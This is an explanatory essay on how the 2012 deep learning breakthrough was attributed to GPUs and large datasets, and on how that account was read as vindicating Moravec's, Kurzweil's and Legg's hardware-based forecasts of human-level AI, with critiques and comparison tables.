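# How the deep learning revival was read as vindicating compute-centric forecasts of AI

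## What happened in 2012, and how was it explained?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting the numbers inside an artificial neural network. Researchers have built such networks since the 1950s, but between the early 1990s and 2012 other methods often beat them, and much of the field lost interest. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the next year or two computer vision researchers switched to neural networks.

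People usually attribute that success to fast graphics processors and large datasets, and little of it to new ideas. This explanation mattered well beyond computer vision because some forecasters had for decades predicted when human-level AI would arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing power. If a lack of computing power had held neural networks back, those forecasts now looked more plausible than their critics had allowed.

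### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In image recognition, the input is the colour value of every pixel, and the output is a score for each thing the picture might show. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A deep network is one with many layers. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images in 2012, slides small grids of weights across the whole picture, so that the same few weights can detect an edge wherever it appears. This takes far fewer parameters than connecting every unit to every pixel.

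The weights start out random, so the network's first guesses are useless. During training, a program adjusts the weights automatically. It feeds in labeled images and measures how wrong the network's scores are. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the output layer towards the input and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next batch. The 2012 network trained on batches of 128 images and went through the full set about 90 times.

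Running a trained model takes much less computation than training it. The weights stay fixed, and each new image needs only one forward pass, from input to output. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, for every image in every round. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's format for decimals. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, puts a forward pass through the 2012 network at about a billion multiply-adds. Since each multiply-add is two operations, the network needs roughly two billion FLOP to classify an image and six billion to learn from it once. The total over a whole training run is the model's training compute, here around 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the AI company OpenAI's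 count. Training compute is an amount of work, unlike a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

### Why graphics processors suit the work

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of enormous numbers of multiply-adds, most of which do not depend on one another's results. A computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, is poorly suited to this work because it has only a handful of powerful cores, and much of each core is circuitry for handling varied and unpredictable programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers developed to draw the images in video games, has hundreds of small, simple cores that all do the same kind of calculation at once.

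According to an older edition of the textbook chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, many slow cores beat a few fast ones partly because power consumption grows roughly with the square of clock speed. A core that runs four times as fast therefore draws as much power as sixteen slow ones, which together do four times as much work as the fast one. Training on CPUs also "quickly exhausted memory bandwidth", as Hooker (2020) puts it in *The Hardware Lottery*, because data has to queue for a single channel between processor and memory. The Toronto group's graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 580, had a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second, against about 0.2 trillion for a four-core CPU of the time, and it could move data to and from memory nearly ten times as fast.

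Three years before the contest, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) at Stanford had measured what this could do for neural networks. Their paper, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Published networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. The researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million, and blamed slow training for keeping other networks small. They timed the same learning procedure on a graphics card and on a dual-core CPU running highly optimised software. The card was 12.9 times faster for the smallest network and 72.6 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million parameters. Training the largest on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and about 35 hours on the CPU. A four-layer network with nearly 100 million parameters took about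 a day to train on the card, when it would previously have taken several weeks.

Later writers repeat the 72.6-fold speed-up, but it is the top of a range. On networks with a more local pattern of connections, Raina and colleagues got a speed-up of about ten. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the graphics card, the calculation took 0.5 per cent of the time and moving data in and out took the rest. So they reorganised the procedure to keep all the parameters on the card permanently and to bring in examples in large, infrequent loads. Anyone who played computer games could buy the hardware, but getting the speed out of it took a fair amount of thought about algorithms. In 2009 they thought it likely that bigger networks would also perform better, but they measured only speed and did not test this.

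### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Its makers gathered the pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. An entry could make five guesses for each test image. Its top-5 error rate was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

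Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 contest as "SuperVision", with a network later named AlexNet after Krizhevsky. It had eight layers of weights, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, according to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The table combines the official results from ImageNet (2012) with the score the paper reports for a single network.

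| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, seven networks averaged, two of them with extra training images | 15.3% |
| Toronto, five networks averaged, contest images only | 16.4% |
| Toronto, one network | 18.2% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo), the runner-up | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The famous comparison of error rates, 15.3 against 26.2 per cent, slightly overstates the network's lead, since averaging several networks and using extra images account for about three points of it. A single network was still eight points ahead of the runner-up, which itself combined several classifiers. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within one point of one another.

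Those three teams also all started from hand-designed features. These were formulas that summarised the edges, textures and colours in a patch of an image, and their output went into a fairly simple classifier. Toronto's network worked from raw pixels and learned its own features, an approach many vision researchers had thought hopeless. In a prologue to the 2017 journal reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

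### How the explanation took shape

The contest showed that a large neural network beat the alternatives. It did not explain why this had taken until 2012, but readers could find an answer in the winning paper. Its introduction ends by saying that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This was a prediction about one network, based on the fact that performance had so far risen as the group made the network larger and trained it longer. But readers could easily apply the same reasoning to the past. If better hardware and more data would bring the next improvement, perhaps the lack of them had delayed this one.

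Backpropagation caused great excitement in the 1980s but then disappointed, especially on networks with many layers, and many researchers concluded that such networks were too hard to train. In a 2017 prologue to "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that this conclusion was incorrect and that deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

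Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, tells the story from the side of the machines in his retrospective *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2021). As an undergraduate in 1990 he wrote a thesis on training a single network on many processors at once, convinced that sixty-four processors in place of one would let neural networks take on more interesting problems. He had the right idea, he now thinks, and the wrong number. Neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and from about 2008, "thanks to Moore's law", computers had it. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

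The factor of a million is a round figure, and Moore's law cannot account for all of it. Doubling every two years from 1990 to 2008 gives a factor of about 500. Reaching a million at that rate takes twenty doublings, or forty years. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as different chip designs, more chips per experiment, or longer training runs.

Hooker's history emphasises that different design. She writes that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning had been in place for decades, and that the delay was in large part due to incompatible hardware. It ended with a "hardware fluke", when a chip for video games turned out to be good at the calculations neural networks need. She compares two experiments at recognising cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores; a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked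 on neural networks since long before the revival, writes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the huge and competitive market for games had driven down the price of graphics cards. Dean and Hooker both credit hardware, but they are describing different things. A forecaster in 1990 could have extended a trend line for transistors, but it is much harder to see how anyone could have used one to predict that video games would help revive neural networks.

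Others repeated the explanation as common knowledge. *Less (Data) Is More* (2019) notes that backpropagation is more than thirty years old and explains why the revolution is happening only now: deeper networks have more parameters, which require more data, which in turn requires more computing power. It describes this account as somewhat simplified. It also notes that the early successes of deep learning enlarged the market for specialised hardware, so after 2012 deep learning influenced hardware as well as the reverse. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks that went back to the 1980s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), told the public that vast amounts of data and an enormous increase in computing power had made the current progress possible.

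Not everyone explains the breakthrough quite this way. The older edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* attributes it to "two key factors", data and hardware, although a few paragraphs earlier it lists several training tricks that were also missing in the 1990s. The current edition lists three catalysts, adding modelling practices that made deep networks trainable. The Computer History Museum, in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, describes neural networks, big datasets and GPU computing as three niche developments that came together in AlexNet, and comments that "each of these needed the other". If so, it may make little sense to ask which of them deserves the credit.

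Most of this is testimony, largely from people who had worked on neural networks or believed in them for years. The story suits them, because it means their methods were sound all along and only the equipment was lacking. They may well be right, and they knew the work better than anyone, but even expert recollection is weak evidence about what would have happened under other conditions.

### Three claims

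The GPU-and-data account, as the explanation may be called, comes apart into three claims:

1. **The algorithms were old.** Backpropagation and convolutional networks both dated from the 1980s or earlier, and AlexNet was in essence a much larger network of a familiar kind.
2. **The hardware and the data were new.** Cheap processors that could train tens of millions of parameters in days, and labelled image collections in the millions, became available only in the years just before 2012.
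3. **The new hardware and data explain the timing.** Neural networks succeeded when they did because these two things had arrived, and with them the same methods would have succeeded earlier.

Dates and specifications can largely settle whether the algorithms were old and the hardware new, though the answer depends heavily on what counts as "the algorithm". Backpropagation was old in 2012, but dropout, a technique AlexNet relied on to keep from memorising its training images, was only months old. The claim about timing is harder to settle because it concerns what would have happened if somebody in 1995 had had a stack of graphics cards and a million labelled photographs. It could be false even if every date is correct, for instance if researchers worked out how to train deep networks in the same few years in which the cards became cheap. It also leaves open how to divide the credit between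 processors and data. The AlexNet team named both in their 2012 paper, but in the epilogue to the 2017 reprint they called the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

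## What did the early hardware forecasts of AI predict?

The belief that AI was short of computing power is much older than the graphics processor. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued for it in the 1970s as a student at Stanford University, and over the next two decades he turned it into a forecast. He estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when such a machine would become cheap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later did the same with different estimates. Hardware-extrapolation forecasts like these predict when the hardware will be available, and the hard part is working out from that when AI will arrive.

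### A millionfold gap

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, a typical computer at the large AI laboratories. He assumed that the eye sends the brain ten images a second, each with a million points, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. He guessed that the brain performs about 1,000 simple operations on each image, such as picking out edges, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code took 160 seconds to do one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec also made a cruder estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each fire or not fire a thousand times a second, and again found the brain about a million times more powerful than the computer.

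He thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of a given amount of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and he expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up, with prices falling a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand machines, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. After a further thousandfold fall in price, it would buy the equivalent of a million, which by his estimate was enough to close the gap. Much of the essay is a design for a network to connect them.

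Moravec thought that faster hardware would help researchers work out how to build intelligent machines, but that it would not become intelligent by itself. He compared the problem to building an aeroplane, which is very difficult with a weak engine. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can work out the finer points of aerodynamics by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. He thought AI researchers were spending their careers looking for computational shortcuts that might not exist. With faster computers, they could try methods that needed more computation, see which worked, and improve those.

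Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that the ideas then current in AI might be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. He used Moravec's arithmetic to propose a test. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed, as Moravec claimed, then Moravec, who had already used several times that much computer time, could run one on a single picture over a weekend and show everyone the result.

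This is a good objection, since a slow computer should only delay the right answer. But needing two days per picture also helps explain why nobody had found the right program. Training AlexNet took about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. McCarthy himself granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its programmers have not understood the task, and he gave chess programs as an example. By his account, most AI researchers believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls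 McCarthy's joking estimate that the field was missing two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### From the retina to the brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of a crash programme and decided to make the argument more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children* (1988). He now started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and engineers had written programs that did a similar job for robots. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its later form, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. (An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers.)

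1. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals whether there is an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. That is a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
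4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how a neuron works. Moravec estimated how much computing a program needs to do what the retina does, so his total already accounts for any undiscovered mechanisms inside the cells. It comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

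The fourth step is much shakier than the others because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and arrived at ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

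In the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually optimised, repetitive and necessarily flat. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network, and he argued that it might compute far more. He also thought Moravec should have counted neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² of them and the retina 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, so his own count implied that it was too large. He reached a higher figure in a separate calculation, which divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, each link carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10¹⁰ MIPS,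 a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for using volume to estimate the brain's computing power. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should get the most computing it can out of each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. He saw little use in counting signals, because what matters is the final result and "not the fuss in doing it". He conceded that the retina might not be typical of the brain. Its circuits might be denser than average because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, which would make his estimate too high. Or the need to be transparent might have limited those circuits, which would make it too low.

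Moravec offered one check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at roughly 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and counted this as support for the estimate. The support is very weak, since nobody had measured that efficiency and he could have called a tenth or a thousandth plausible too.

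### From the brain to a date

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he did not think anyone would use one for work any person could do when it could run physics simulations instead. Human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000.

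To estimate when suitable hardware would arrive, Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought since 1900, using 150 computers and calculators. That figure had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. In *Mind Children* he had expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He had raised the requirement tenfold in ten years but kept much the same date, because prices had been falling faster than he expected.

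If computing power doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's power that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Errors about the rate of growth can move it further. Moravec put the power available to AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. That would happen in about 2016 at his fastest rate (doubling every year), 2024 at the middle rate (every 18 months) and 2033 at the slowest (every two years).

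In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040, ten years or more after computers became as powerful as a brain. He expected a commercial robot industry to fill the gap, with products that would gain abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them, starting with those of a lizard in 2010.

Moravec's estimate was also a speed, the rate at which a finished machine has to run, and did not cover training compute. He expected training to happen on bigger computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot. These would work through large training sets, and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. But he did not estimate how much computation that training would take or factor it into the date he forecast.

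### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Anyone who ties AI progress to hardware has to explain why AI advanced so little between 1960 and 1990, when computers were improving enormously. Moravec argued that AI researchers never got to use the added power. General computing power grew 100,000-fold over those thirty years, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. His history of the machines follows, with the PDP-10's price taken from his 2004 account.

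| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

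In the 1950s a handful of AI centres had the largest computers. Then funding shrank, the number of researchers grew, and each new generation of hardware gave more people a machine of the same speed for less money. By the mid-1980s researchers were glad to have their own computers instead of waiting their turn on a shared one. Habit also kept speeds from rising, as did a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 prices could fall no further, so speeds rose instead, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

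Moravec thought the results came at once. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, and ten years later they were driving across country. At 10 MIPS, the good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS there were programs that learned the shapes from examples. Chess was the exception to the freeze. Chess programs improved steadily throughout because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

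The same table casts doubt on Moravec's own forecasts. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million small computers within ten years. By his later price figures, that sum bought about a hundred workstations, 10,000 times fewer. And if the computing power available to AI programs could stay flat for three decades while prices fell steeply, a price curve alone cannot show when AI researchers will have the machines they need, because that also depends on how much money they get and how many of them share it.

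### Whose computer sets the pace?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec thought AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer available to any researcher. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up progress greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best one, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had had a fast machine before 1990, but Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

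Moravec tried a parallel computer in 1992, but its processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He thought that firing the people at 99 per cent of AI sites and giving their equipment to the other 1 per cent would have put the remaining sites about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, even this would be a gain, since the remaining sites would each still have ten times as much computing.

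Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with support. A workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Spending on computing stays at $100 million a year, however many researchers share it.

| Researchers | Computing power of each, against the baseline | Year in which full AI becomes possible |
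|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | 14 |

The last column assumes that the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time, and Moravec did not believe ten people could. He saw AI research as trial and error, much of which depends on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was unfinished because it did not specify how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, or how the rate of successful trials depends on researchers and on machines. If any number of people could work in parallel without getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of researchers.

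This was a bigger concession than Moravec seems to have noticed. He still called computer power the "pacing factor" under current circumstances, and he may have been right. But once the number of discoveries also matters, the date when hardware matches the brain is at best the earliest date for AI, and his calculation did not measure how long the discoveries would take.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown progress keeping pace with hardware in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson said many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they saw that computing power limited progress there. They had chosen fields where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and he saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with that. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying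 to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He held that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec said only that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed, and that he hoped the robot industry would pay for it.

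Another commentator, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that not much had come of it. He wrote that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested that specialised chips might bring the date forward. Moravec agreed that such chips sometimes helped, citing the graphics hardware then appearing in personal computers, but thought the advantage might not last because general-purpose processors tended to catch up.

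### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. He lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but kept the 2023 date. He added that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

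He also had his own view of the trend. Moore's law would end by 2019, he wrote, but it was only the fifth technology to make computing cheaper at an exponential rate, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and a sixth would follow. The growth rate was itself growing. From 49 machines he fitted a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^t − 11), where t is the number of centuries since 1900.

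By this formula, $1,000 buys 10^9.4 calculations per second in 2000 and 10^16 in 2023. Accelerating growth brings the second date forward by only three or four years. If growth had stayed at the formula's rate for 2000, about 1.8-fold a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2026 or 2027.

Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, yet they forecast nearly the same date. One reason is that Kurzweil, as he mentions in passing, counted calculations of the kind neural networks use for the years from 2000 on, and he took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. This assumption offsets all but a factor of two of the difference, so the matching dates are poor evidence that either estimate was right.

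Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design, and this work to progress exponentially as well. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year in which AI will be able to do everything a human can, and 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

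Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used hardware trends more loosely. In his end-of-year blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the measured speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and expected about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020. He did not estimate when computers would match the brain's computing power. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because researchers could search for algorithms faster and use less efficient ones.

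| Forecast | Estimate for the brain, operations per second | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer by 2030 | Within about 50 years |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer in the 2020s | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2001–05 | 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing around 2023 | 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | None | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020 | Most likely 2025, average 2028 |

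Legg was the only one of the three to state his uncertainty as a probability distribution. He gave a 90 per cent chance that AI of roughly human level would arrive between 2018 and 2036, and at the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged. A reader, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be so confident when others with similar expertise disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that his sample was quite likely biased.

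His optimism about algorithms came mostly from neuroscience. Researchers had found that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some existing computer programs, which suggested to him that those programs were on the right track. The cortex was harder to understand, and he did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks or one of several similar methods would be good enough to take its place. He had recently read a paper, very probably the Stanford experiment by Raina, Madhavan and Ng, in which graphics cards made such networks learn about 100 times faster. He also noted that a personal computer with two of the latest cards could already do about 10¹³ FLOP per second.

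## Why was deep learning's success read as proving the forecasts right?

Few people believed Moravec's forecasts when he made them. After 2012, neural networks kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power, and some observers went back to his papers and decided he had been right.

Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher at Oxford, designed neural networks with carefully chosen assumptions built in. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute overtook his work. In *Reflections on 2025*, he compares the experience to a religious conversion. He calls his new belief the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He most values a sentence from Moravec's 1998 paper, where Moravec wrote that AI tends to improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. Because the computers due in the next few years will be far more powerful than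 those of 2025, Albanie concludes that AI is not approaching a plateau.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for an essay on the scaling hypothesis, wrote *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) in April 2026, when a journalist arranged to interview Moravec. Gwern first asks why Moravec has been silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication". In other questions, Gwern calls Moravec's 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate" and asks why nearly everyone else was wrong. Gwern also asks what the forecasts underweighted, such as training data, better algorithms or willingness to spend. A revised list, which Gwern got from the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, includes the sharper question of which part of the forecast was "accidentally right".

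In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole practice of forecasting AI from estimates of the brain. Jacob Cannell, who had argued in 2015 that intelligence comes from scaling up simple learning algorithms, defended Moravec in the comments, saying the essay misrepresented him. In other comments, he credited Moravec with foreseeing that progress would follow smoothly from Moore's law and that AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. But Cannell also thought that computers had already caught up with the brain or soon would, which left most of the uncertainty about AI in the software. If so, hardware trends can no longer help much in predicting when AI will arrive.

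### From a successful method to a confirmed forecast

None of the three sets out the whole argument. Put together from what they wrote, it runs roughly like this:

1. Moravec held that AI lacked computing power, while most leading researchers held that it lacked ideas.
2. After 2012 neural networks succeeded with methods from the 1980s on vastly faster machines.
3. So computing power was what had been missing.
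4. Computing power became cheap about when Moravec forecast.
5. So human-level AI will probably arrive about when he forecast, too.

The second premise is the GPU-and-data account, whose weak point is the claim that old methods would have worked earlier on better machines. Still, the success of neural networks favours Moravec over McCarthy. If the field had needed several Einsteins, it would be surprising for an algorithm from the 1980s to dominate computer vision once it ran on two gaming GPUs. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the 2012 method was old.

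The last step is much weaker. A shortage of computing power may well have held AI back until 2012, but it doesn't follow that the shortage ends once computers are as fast as the brain. AlexNet's success showed that about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training was enough to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, but nobody could infer from this how much would be enough for everything else people do.

Albanie and Gwern also introduce a selection problem by starting from a forecaster who did well. Muehlhauser (2016), studying AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from the forecasts themselves and tracked down many of the originals to read them in context. Several early ones were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an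 explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level systems within 20 years, but 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

Forecasters had offered so many dates that some were bound to be nearly right. The forecasts were also less independent than their number suggests, since about 70 per cent of one widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's subjects in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser found that people commonly exaggerate the early hype, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect at all. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time, a useful exercise for anyone who now finds Moravec's case obvious. He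 guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI persuasive.

### Five claims

"Vindication" could refer to any of five things Moravec claimed, and they have fared very differently.

| Claim | Moravec's version | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of hardware | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s | About right, thanks to graphics processors |
| Brain estimate | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | Unconfirmed |
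| Capability follows hardware | AI improves as fast as researchers' computers | Right in direction, unreliable in timing |
| Date of human-level AI | Common by 2038 (1988 forecast); 2040 (1999 forecast) | Not yet due |
| Kind of program | Specialised modules, developed through robots | Largely wrong |

#### The price of hardware

Moravec counted instructions, whereas makers of graphics cards count FLOP. Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, converted one to the other with a formula fitted to real computers:

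millions of FLOP per second = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

This turns 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $999, has a peak speed of nearly twice that, about 5.6 × 10¹³ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the target is 10¹⁴ and the card reaches a little over half of it. The rest of the computer adds to the price, but $1,000 was worth roughly twice as much in 1998 as it is now. Moravec's forecast was very good for one made more than 25 years ahead.

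The 1988 version of the forecast, which Gwern praises, was that $1,000 would buy 10¹³ operations per second by 2030. If anything, this was too cautious, since NVIDIA was selling a card with that peak speed for $699 in 2017.

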